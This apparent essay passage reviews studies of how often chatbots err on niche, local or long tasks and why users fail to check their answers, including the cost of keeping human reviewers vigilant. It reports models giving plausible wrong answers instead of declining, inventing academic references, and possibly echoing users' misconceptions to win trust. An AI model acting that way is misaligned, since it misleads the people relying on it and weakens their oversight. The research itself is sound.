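In almost every case, models gave fewer correct answers as difficulty rose, but they also got easy questions wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. A model might fail to add 3,913 and 92 even though a user who had seen it add 50-digit numbers could reasonably expect it to succeed.

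Newer models, which developers had trained to follow instructions and give answers that people liked, avoided far fewer questions than older ones. They correctly answered some of the questions that older models had avoided, but gave plausible wrong answers to many others. The models were hardly more likely to decline difficult questions than easy ones, even though they were more likely to get the difficult ones wrong.

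Zhou and colleagues also asked people recruited online to judge whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. People seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a fairly wide range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Elsewhere, they accepted too many wrong answers at almost every level of difficulty for their checks to be safe to rely on. They could tell which questions were hard, but they still often accepted wrong answers to them.

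Most of these people weren't experts, and someone with the right training would have caught more errors. In the geography task, harder questions were also about less well-known cities, so part of the apparent effect of difficulty is an effect of rarity. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as leading models now do.

Zhou and colleagues took their hardest science questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems. Artificial Analysis reports that on GPQA Diamond, the 198 most challenging of these problems, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, even with access to the web. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93%. A non-expert who disagreed with the model on these questions would usually be wrong.

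The 93% includes questions that Claude Fable 5 refused and another Claude model then answered. If refusals count as failures, Claude Fable 5 scored 56%. But the refusals came from Anthropic's safety restrictions, and a user would see them, so they don't add to the errors that people miss.

Difficulty still causes some errors. Claude Fable 5 scored 53%, then a record, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that specialists vetted. Many of those questions require specialised knowledge as well as reasoning, so some of the failures may occur because that knowledge is rare.

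Kalai and colleagues give an example that shows why models have improved so quickly on some hard questions. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. More reasoning helped because the question contained everything needed for the answer. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, because the question doesn't contain the information it needs. This difference helps explain why models can prove major theorems and still get the date of a local deadline wrong.

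### Long tasks

Longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, regardless of how the others went. It will finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. Halving the error rate per step raises that to 61%.

In actual use, success falls less steeply than this. For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed two million records of Claude's work from November 2025, when most people were using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half came from its chatbot, Claude.ai, and half from its API, which mostly carries requests from businesses' software.

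| What Anthropic compared | Easier or shorter | Harder or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling a task requires | 70% success (less than high school) | 66% (college degree) |
| Subject, on Claude.ai | 78% (managing everyday life) | 61% (software development) |
| Time a person would need, on the API | About 60% (under one hour) | About 45% (over five hours) |

The figures by subject come from Anthropic's full report, and the figures by length come from The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

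If errors simply compounded, a model that succeeded on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on only about 8% of five-hour ones. The actual figure was around 45%, partly because, as Anthropic notes, people bring Claude tasks they are more confident will work. The long tasks in the data are therefore probably easier for Claude than long tasks chosen at random.

Being able to correct the model also helps. Anthropic estimated that success fell to 50% on tasks that take about 3.5 hours on the API, where Anthropic could see only one request and one response at a time, and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, where users can go back and forth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a fixed set of tasks and estimated the same model's 50% point at about two hours.

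The schooling a task requires has a surprisingly small effect on failures. A user who moved entirely from the simplest tasks to college-level ones would see the failure rate rise from 30% to 34%. In the formula for the missed-error rate, that increase would have little effect compared with halving the checking rate.

But a failed task isn't the same as a wrong answer. Users can often see that a program won't run. Some confident mistakes may also have counted as successes, because Claude again judged its own success. These figures also come from a model that is now about a year old. They support the claim that longer tasks fail more often, but they are a poor guide to how often current models fail or how many failures go unnoticed.

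### Rules that depend on place and date

Questions about voting are usually short and don't require specialized education to answer, but the answers can vary by state or county and change from one election to the next. A rule that changed after a model's training ended is a particular problem, because the training text may include the old version thousands of times and the new one not at all.

This could help explain why chatbots got the standard deduction wrong in NerdWallet's test. The figure appears in many places, but it changes every year.

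Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, and Gardner (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers asked about 63 closely contested races, using the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics included outdated or inaccurate information. The errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

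The choice of chatbot affected accuracy more than the choice of question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If the seven chatbots each gave about the same number of answers, the other four would have averaged about 7%.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the findings for NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' responses. Anthropic objected that some of the research had used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. Anthropic's objection, even if correct, would not explain Copilot's errors.

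Other tests found many errors, though they counted different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a Forum AI study in which four chatbots made at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. The study also covered other news, and Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* says the Forum AI researchers found that the chatbots had particular difficulty with breaking news.

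Election offices publish their deadlines, so web search should fix many of these errors if the chatbot finds a correct page for the right place and the right election. The tools in the midterm test drew on the web, and across the whole project the researchers collected more than 1.5 million citations from about 152,000 answers.

For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't taking place, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The errors often came from websites the chatbots cited, which also seemed to have used AI to produce their content. Search can therefore fill a gap in a model's training text with a bad source, and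 the citation may make the answer look more reliable than it is.

In one test, AI tools refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This is a serious disadvantage for Spanish speakers, but it is less dangerous than a wrong answer because people can tell that the tool hasn't answered.

### How fast the boundary moves

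The premise that models make more errors on hard and niche questions holds up better for niche ones. When the answer follows from well-known principles, difficulty now predicts errors only weakly, at least up to the level of a graduate exam. Models still often make errors on obscure facts they have to recall, and on rules that are local or have recently changed. They also fail more often on long tasks, though some of those failures are easy to see.

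Models are improving quickly even on obscure facts. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark of factual recall in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Two later versions of the leaderboard (both Artificial Analysis, 2026) and the current one show how the leaders have changed.

| Leaderboard | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Wrong answers from the most accurate model |
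|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | About 37% |
| Later in 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | About 24% |
| Version 1.1, autumn 2026 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | About 22% |

The last column is accuracy minus the model's net score. The final row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because version 1.1 dropped the easiest questions and most models score lower on it, so the true improvement is probably larger than the table shows.

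In the worked example, error rates had to fall by about two-thirds to offset the user asking more niche questions and checking fewer answers. Based on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from later in 2026, switching from GPT-5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 would cut wrong answers to these recall questions by only about a third. Switching to Gemini 4 Carbon instead would cut them by well over two-thirds, mostly because it declines far more questions. Whether better models make up for worse habits may therefore depend more on how often they decline to guess than on how much they know.

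Progress on election questions is harder to judge. Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers in a study published in May, and the October test found clear factual errors in 5.1% of answers across all its questions. The two studies used different questions, chatbots and definitions of an error, so the lower rate is very weak evidence of improvement.

There is also less reason to expect models to improve steadily on recent facts. If one model lacks a person's birthday, the next may learn it from its training text, and the date will still be correct. But by the time a new model has learned this year's voter registration deadline, voters will be asking about the next election.

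## Whether people know which answers to check, and find the errors

Someone who knew that chatbots are weakest on obscure facts, local rules and recent changes could check a few answers and still catch most of the errors. According to the fourth premise, most users don't do this. They can either check answers that were already right or check a wrong answer without finding the mistake.

### What people expect an AI to be good at

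Where people check depends partly on where they expect mistakes. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers matched the human and AI partners so that they had similar scores in each subject. Two-thirds of participants learned the true scores after every set.

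Participants who never saw the scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the scores still expected an AI's abilities in the four subjects to be much more closely correlated than a person's, though both were about equally uneven. They noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but after four sets on each subject, their estimates for individual subjects were still too close to the AI's overall average.

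When the AI did badly in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including maths and video games, where their estimates were already too low. If good results in one subject similarly raise estimates for others, a run of correct filing dates would make the illustrator more confident in the AI's answers about cryptocurrency. A user who expects about the same accuracy in every subject has no reason to check one more than another, which makes the covariance between errors and checking zero in the missed-error formula. The experiment used early language models, but the finding is about people, who may have changed less.

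People also tend to assume that problems that are hard for them are also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school maths problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people failed it. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people found harder, though they expected its performance to fall only about half as steeply as a person's. On the podcast Colloquy, the researchers said people overestimated the AI on easier problems and underestimated it on harder ones.

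Feedback helped, but not everyone learned from it. In a second experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned the result each time. The problems were of two types, marked by colour. People did better than the AI on one type (78% against 66%) and worse on the other (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for the second type. Just over half of the participants (55%) settled on that policy when the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, and 73% did when the researchers presented it as a "black box". These conditions were very good for learning, whereas chatbot users don't get colour-coded questions and rarely learn the result of every answer.

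Whether an AI gets a question wrong now depends more on how rare the subject is than on how difficult the question is. Difficulty is sometimes a useful guide, and Zhou and colleagues found that older models made more errors as it rose. But questions about rare subjects often look easy, as the illustrator's crypto question did, so someone who checks whatever looks difficult would check the graduate physics and skip the crypto.

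It isn't clear that experience improves these expectations. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) paid people to predict which choices GPT-4o would make for a human user in economic decisions, such as how much risk to take. Participants' predictions leaned toward what they would have chosen themselves, and those with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. This evidence is only suggestive, because predicting a model's choices is different from predicting its factual errors. Teaching people about a model's typical failures has had mixed results. In an experiment described in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), such teaching improved people's predictions of where the model would fail in some subject areas but worsened them in four, perhaps because people applied a warning about calculations to any question that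 sounded mathematical.

### Errors on easy tasks and on hard ones

If people assume that tasks that are hard for them are also hard for AI, an error on an easy task should lower their confidence in it more than an error on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

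More errors lowered the bids, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. People bid $0.23 after seeing it fail on easy ones and $0.25 after seeing it fail on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Easy errors lowered people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them more than hard errors did. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors also bid less than those who saw five hard ones. For most people, though, the change in opinion didn't affect what they would pay.

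This suggests that people keep a rough count of an AI's errors and pay less attention to where they occur. But the averages combine bids on simple and complex diagrams, so they don't directly test whether people know where the errors are. Participants who had seen the tool fail on complex diagrams may have bid less on those and more on the simple ones, which would be the right response. Bids also fell by only 22%, while the tool's success rate fell by 44%, from 90% to 50%. However, ten examples are a small sample, and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had reason not to rely on its record alone.

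### What people check in practice

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January. In about 12% of them, Claude produced a document, code, an app or something similar. Users in those conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. They were also 14.7 points more likely to spell out what they wanted, so they seem to have put more effort into the request than into checking the result.

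Anthropic finds this notable because Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks. But it also suggests that accuracy may matter less in designing a screen than in analysing a contract, and that users may have run the code, tried the app or shown the draft to a colleague outside the conversation. A programmer who runs ten tests has checked more thoroughly than one who types "are you sure?", but Anthropic could only have seen the question. It also left out brief exchanges, so the data don't include people who took the first answer and left.

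Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 cases in which a chatbot said something checkable and the user replied. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Among longer conversations, the tenth with the most scrutiny included 14.0% of those about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. This is roughly what one would hope for, since facts and technical fixes can be wrong in ways that wording can't.

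Biswas and Lin's results don't show that users were good at picking out the wrong answers within a subject, because the study didn't measure whether answers were correct. Technical help may attract more complaints simply because users can see when a fix fails. Users were only slightly more likely to ask for confirmation when the chatbot had expressed uncertainty. They also often had no link to open. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address, although the saved records may have lost some links.

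These records show what people typed but not why. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers do work they had already planned to do with a chatbot. Participants thought aloud as they worked and didn't know that the study was about verification.

Participants often checked an answer because it clashed with something they already knew. Those who asked for a summary of a paper they had read went back to the paper when the summary seemed off. When they hadn't read the paper, they often accepted the summary. One participant came across a kind of evaluation that was new to her, said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful", and didn't check it. People who check only when an answer clashes with what they know will miss errors in subjects they don't know.

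Participants also considered whether checking was worth the effort. One noticed that ChatGPT had named the wrong version of a model but ignored the error because the difference didn't matter for her purposes. She did want to check a claim about where the paper's data came from. Six participants put off checking until they were ready to use the information in their own work.

Waiting to check an answer until it is needed makes sense because it avoids checking answers that are never used, but a wrong answer can cause harm before then. One participant was looking for papers and didn't want systematic reviews, which summarise other studies. An AI search tool wrongly labelled a paper as a systematic review, so he discarded it. He had no reason to check the label later, because he was no longer using the paper.

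A successful check could also lead people to stop checking. One participant looked up a quotation that seemed doubtful, found that it was close enough and accepted the next two without looking them up. With only 16 people working for half an hour each, the study can't show how common any of this is. But it shows that people have reasons for what they check, and some of those reasons lead them away from the errors.

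### Checks that miss the error

*Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields (2026)* reports that between 93% and 100% of the students who used language models for an assignment said they verified the output. Their most consistently used method was their own reasoning, which 71% to 82% of them reported using. This method works well only for mistakes the student would recognise.

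Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well such checks work by planting errors. They had 36 people use an AI agent to write six short Python programs. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests participants had to run. Participants knew those tests covered only basic functions.

They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. When they missed it, they usually thought the program was fine, and in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

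The researchers traced how far participants got in each case.

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked in some way beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this path. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where people checked in ways that were unlikely to work, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code.

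In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, the participant had to suspect a problem with refunds. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

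In the missed-error formula, the checking rate was about 92% and the detection rate was about 43%, counting only fixed defects as caught. These people would have looked very careful in a survey that asked whether they had checked the code.

Skill with Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that users may not get better at this just by using the tools.

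In the second half, after seeing how their first three programs had really performed, people fixed 51% of the defects, up from 28%, though they were no more likely to check. More of their checks seem to have been relevant, and they were better at recognising a defect when they saw one, but practice may explain some of the improvement. They caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

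The 43% isn't a general detection rate, because the tasks were short and low-stakes and some defects were much easier to find than others. Participants caught one defect 75% of the time and another 8% of the time.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar problem when people were judging rather than testing. They showed 86 Python programmers assertions (statements about what a program should do) written by a language model. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. If each judgement was a yes or no, they rejected about half of the wrong assertions and a quarter of the right ones, which is only a little better than guessing. Explanations in plain English did not help overall.

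*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that the explanations models normally give also did little to help participants tell which answers were likely to be right. On multiple-choice questions, most of the participants' misjudgement was overconfidence in the answers. The models' internal confidence was a much better guide to accuracy, but users don't normally see it.

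### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who realise they don't know something have a reason to look it up. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total to see whether access to an AI changes how often people admit they don't know. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. In most of the experiments, some participants could also ask an AI.

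In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could consult it declined 6% and 3%.

The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would be wrong. They chose details too minor for many people to have written about, and a model that got them wrong almost every time. So people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the groups with no money at stake, they were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people on their own. Some people with the AI must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. Only one experiment measured confidence, and in its groups with no money at stake, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

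In the third round of experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing, and a reminder appeared with every question. The fourth column shows what each group would have gained or lost per question under those rules.

| Group | Declined to answer | Right | Gain or loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | −1.2 cents |
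| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | −0.5 cents |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | −7.6 cents |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | −6.0 cents |

Money made people somewhat more careful with the AI. They consulted it on an average of about 4.5 of the six questions, instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But they would still have done much better without it.

Because the AI was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't show how much harm AI access does in normal use. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the design rules out sensible delegation as an explanation, since nobody could gain by deferring to this AI, but participants didn't know that. The researchers also tried three leading models, which often got the questions right, except for one question that all three got wrong. Someone used to models like those could reasonably expect a useful answer and couldn't tell that these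 questions were different.

That makes the experiments fairly similar to asking an unmarked niche question. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked anything up, so a drop in "I don't know" answers doesn't show that they checked less. Still, people who feel 76% sure have less reason to check than people who feel 30% sure.

### Why niche questions are hard on both counts

Users seem to have a general sense that AI answers on niche subjects are more likely to be wrong. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust (2025)*, an interview study of ChatGPT users, people said errors often came up on highly specific or technical topics. Most thought they could usually spot them, especially when they knew the subject. One relied on whether an answer sounded like "a weird way to say it", which is little help when a wrong answer is fluent.

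But an unfamiliar question doesn't always look specific or technical to the person asking it. The illustrator would have needed to know a little about how the tax authorities treat cryptocurrency to find a $3,000 threshold odd. People who know the subject can both suspect an error and think of a test for it, as the better Python programmers did. People who don't are less likely to do either. Suppose a user checks half of the answers on subjects she knows and finds 80% of the errors in the answers she checks, so that she catches 40% of all the errors. If both percentages are halved on subjects she doesn't know, she catches only 10%.

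When a question is niche but familiar to the person asking, the main difficulty is confirming the answer. An expert on a minor poet may doubt a date at once but find nothing to check it against. One of the academics Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed was working in a new research area and asked a chatbot for sources three times. It gave her invented references in proper academic style and kept repeating the same two links, which were only partly relevant.

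The illustrator had the opposite problem. She had a good source in the IRS website but no suspicion to send her there.

### Whether the stakes point to the errors

People check more when a mistake would matter more. The academics were stricter about what went into their own papers, and one of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that he would have checked more if the tasks had been high-stakes. In the film experiments, even ten cents made people more careful. If high stakes and high error rates went together, people could check the answers most likely to be wrong without knowing where models fail.

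Questions with higher stakes may be slightly more likely to get wrong answers. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude succeeded less often at software development than at managing everyday life, and mistakes at work probably matter more on average. But there are many exceptions. Missing a tax deadline can be expensive, yet chatbots nearly always get the date right. One of the AI's errors was about something trivial, the colour of a cartoon turtle. None of these studies compared the stakes of people's questions with the error rates on them, and the film experiments couldn't, because the AI was wrong about almost everything.

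Suppose stakes and error rates are unrelated. Half of a user's routine questions and half of her niche ones are important, and she checks 80% of the important answers and 10% of the rest. She then checks 45% of the answers in each group, so the covariance between errors and checking is zero. If her checks reveal 80% of the errors in the answers she checks, she catches 36% of all errors, the same as if she had picked that many answers at random.

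She still benefits considerably from checking the answers that matter most. If an error on an important question causes ten times the loss of one on an unimportant question, she avoids 59% of the total loss, compared with 36% from checking at random. This is a good reply to the claim that people check foolishly, but not to the claim that they miss a large share of the errors.

It also assumes that people can tell what is at stake, and sometimes they have only the chatbot's answer to go by. The illustrator might well have checked a rule that could get her into trouble with the IRS. But according to the chatbot there was nothing to report, and if that were true, leaving out her crypto income would have carried no risk.

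## Why misplaced trust may fail to correct itself

The illustrator had no reason to doubt the chatbot's rule on cryptocurrency, even after she followed it. She filed her return, nothing happened, and the answer seemed to have worked as well as the one about filing dates. People who learn whether an answer was right only when they check it get selective feedback. An unchecked error looks like a success to them, so trust they formed on easy questions can survive a long run of wrong answers on harder ones.

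In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices who made charts with ChatGPT reported high trust and satisfaction, although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. Seven took ChatGPT's ability to follow their instructions as a sign that they could trust it. The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data.

### Good experiences that end the checking

Researchers who study learning call a related problem the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that people who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are. Someone who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back, so she never finds out that she was unlucky. She does correct the opposite mistake, because a good meal at a bad restaurant leads her to return and she soon learns that it is bad.

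Good experiences with a chatbot can stop a user from learning how accurate it is. If she finds no errors, she checks less and keeps whatever opinion she has, whereas finding an error leads her to check more and get a better idea of its accuracy. The consequences are worse than when a disappointed diner stops eating at a restaurant, because the satisfied chatbot user keeps accepting answers she no longer checks.

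Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias can be upward as well as downward. Suppose an option's results average zero, with a standard deviation of one. A learner tries it twice, then tries it ten more times if the first two results averaged below zero, but only once more if they averaged above zero. The average of all her results will be about 0.14 too high, on average, because ten more results dilute a bad start much more than one more result dilutes a good start.

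This bias shrinks as people see more results, so it lasts only if they nearly stop checking. Denrell shows that learners who correctly allow for how little they have seen are right on average, even though most of them end up slightly too optimistic. Selective feedback therefore can't explain a large error in trust unless people also read too much into what they have seen.

### Fifty right answers and twenty niche questions

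For example, a hypothetical new user starts out thinking that any accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. She checks 50 routine answers and finds that all of them are right. By the standard formula for this starting belief, she should now give the next routine answer a 51/52 chance of being right, or about 98%.

She then asks 20 niche questions, of which the chatbot gets 30% wrong. She checks 5% of the answers, and a check reveals an error 80% of the time. About six answers are wrong, but the chance that she discovers none of them is

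(1 − 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.8)^20 ≈ 79%

On average, she would accept 24 wrong niche answers before she caught one.

If she counts the 20 answers as successes, her estimate rises to 71/72, or nearly 99%. Even catching an error might not help much, because adding one wrong answer to the 50 right ones lowers her estimate only to 51/53, or 96%. If she kept a separate count for niche questions, the same error would lead her to expect the chatbot to get only a third of them right, which would be too pessimistic but would make her check its answers.

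Her low checking rate also looks sensible to her. With the illustrator's costs, a check that takes $5 of her time seems to be worth only about $3, but it is actually worth $48. She could find this out only by making checks that, by her estimate, aren't worth making.

People seem to carry their opinion of an AI from one subject to another, as Kelly and colleagues found with trivia questions. They may also fail to learn from errors they half notice. In two experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant made either true or false claims. Participants who got no feedback were less easily persuaded by the false claims, but by the last trial they trusted the assistant that made them as much as others trusted the one that made true claims. They apparently needed someone to confirm their doubts before they would trust the assistant less.

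Without feedback, people may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) varied how often advisers agreed with participants separately from how often the advisers were right. When participants got no feedback, the trust they reported depended on agreement and not on accuracy. Advice from accurate advisers still had a larger effect on participants' confidence in their answers, so they were somewhat sensitive to accuracy even though their reported trust didn't reflect it. A chatbot that repeats a user's misconception could gain the user's trust in this way.

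Professionals who supervise a machine can face the same problem. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan model a decision-maker who learns whether the machine was right only if they act, as a doctor learns from doing a biopsy but not from deciding against one. Under some conditions, the decision-maker never works out whether the machine is better than they are, and under others they may wrongly conclude that it is.

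### The cost of keeping people vigilant

Supervisors can also have good reason to stop checking even when they know exactly how often the AI fails. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that when errors are rare, the effort of careful review is nearly always spent on work that was already correct. The pay needed to keep people reviewing therefore rises as the AI improves.

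Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The AI gets a task wrong with probability p. A worker who reviews its output catches a wrong answer with probability q, which rises with effort, so the accuracy of the finished work is

1 − p × (1 − q)

Suppose an employer can't see how much effort a worker puts into reviewing AI answers, so it pays a bonus for each correct result instead. A careful review costs the worker $2 of effort and catches 80% of errors. If the AI gets a fraction p of tasks wrong, reviewing raises the worker's chance of a bonus by 0.8 × p, so the bonus must be at least $2 / (0.8 × p) to make reviewing worthwhile. That is $25 when the AI gets 10% of tasks wrong and $250 when it gets 1% wrong. The employer would pay nearly all of that money for tasks that the AI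 got right.

Yin and colleagues prove that with any such per-task bonus, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. Paying only for a random sample of tasks doesn't help. More complex schemes, such as a bonus for high overall accuracy, may slow the increase, but the cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

The result depends on an employer being able to pay workers but not fine them. A $250 fine for each error would create the same incentive as a $250 bonus for each correct result, and careful workers would rarely have to pay it. Professionals who are personally liable for mistakes work under roughly these terms, though few ordinary employees would accept them.

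A large enough improvement in an AI can make up for less review. But if reviewers who catch 80% of errors stop checking when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 3%, the share of finished work that is wrong rises from 2% to 3%.

Some experiments fit the prediction about effort. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people put in less effort when the AI was confident, though they also gave its predictions too little weight because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and didn't improve over time. Recruiters with a worse AI stayed more alert and got better at the job.

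According to Wharton, oversight costs less when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the invented query mix from the start of the worked example, the overall error rate is 4.6%, so an employer whose workers can't tell the questions apart would have to offer a bonus of about $54 on every answer. If the workers could recognise the niche questions, where the error rate is 30%, a bonus of about $8 on those would be enough to get them checked.

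The incentive problem arises mainly when the person checking the AI's work doesn't bear the loss from a missed error. It matters less for the illustrator, who bears the loss herself, than for an accountancy firm whose junior staff review AI-written tax returns.

### Checking skill that fades

People who let an AI judge for them may also become worse at judging for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone.

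The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But when participants judged new items without help straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was in spotting fakes. According to Conner-Simons, about a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance fell. These participants would have had little reason to practise.

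The evidence of lasting damage is weaker than the 15-point drop suggests. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the larger drop. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show how people would have done over the same month without it. The task was also judging news pictures, which is different from checking a chatbot's answer against a source.

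In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review other evidence that people lose skills they hand over to machines. They are especially worried that people who learn a new task with AI may never acquire the knowledge they would need to supervise the AI.

Becoming worse at spotting errors does little extra harm to someone who hardly ever checks. If the user with 20 niche questions caught 65% of the errors in the answers she checked, instead of 80%, her chance of discovering no errors would rise only from 79% to 82%. For someone who checked half the answers, it would rise from 8% to 13%. The loss of skill matters most to people who check often, and the low-prevalence effect may already have lowered their detection rate.

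### What can break the loop

Users can learn of an error without checking for it, such as when a program crashes, a client complains or the IRS sends a letter. The table adds this possibility to the same invented example, with 20 niche questions, a 30% error rate and checks that catch 80% of errors. It shows the chance that the user learns of no errors.

| Answers checked | No missed errors surface | 10% of missed errors surface | Half of missed errors surface |
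|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 43% | 3% |
| 20% | 37% | 22% | 2% |
| 50% | 8% | 5% | 1% |

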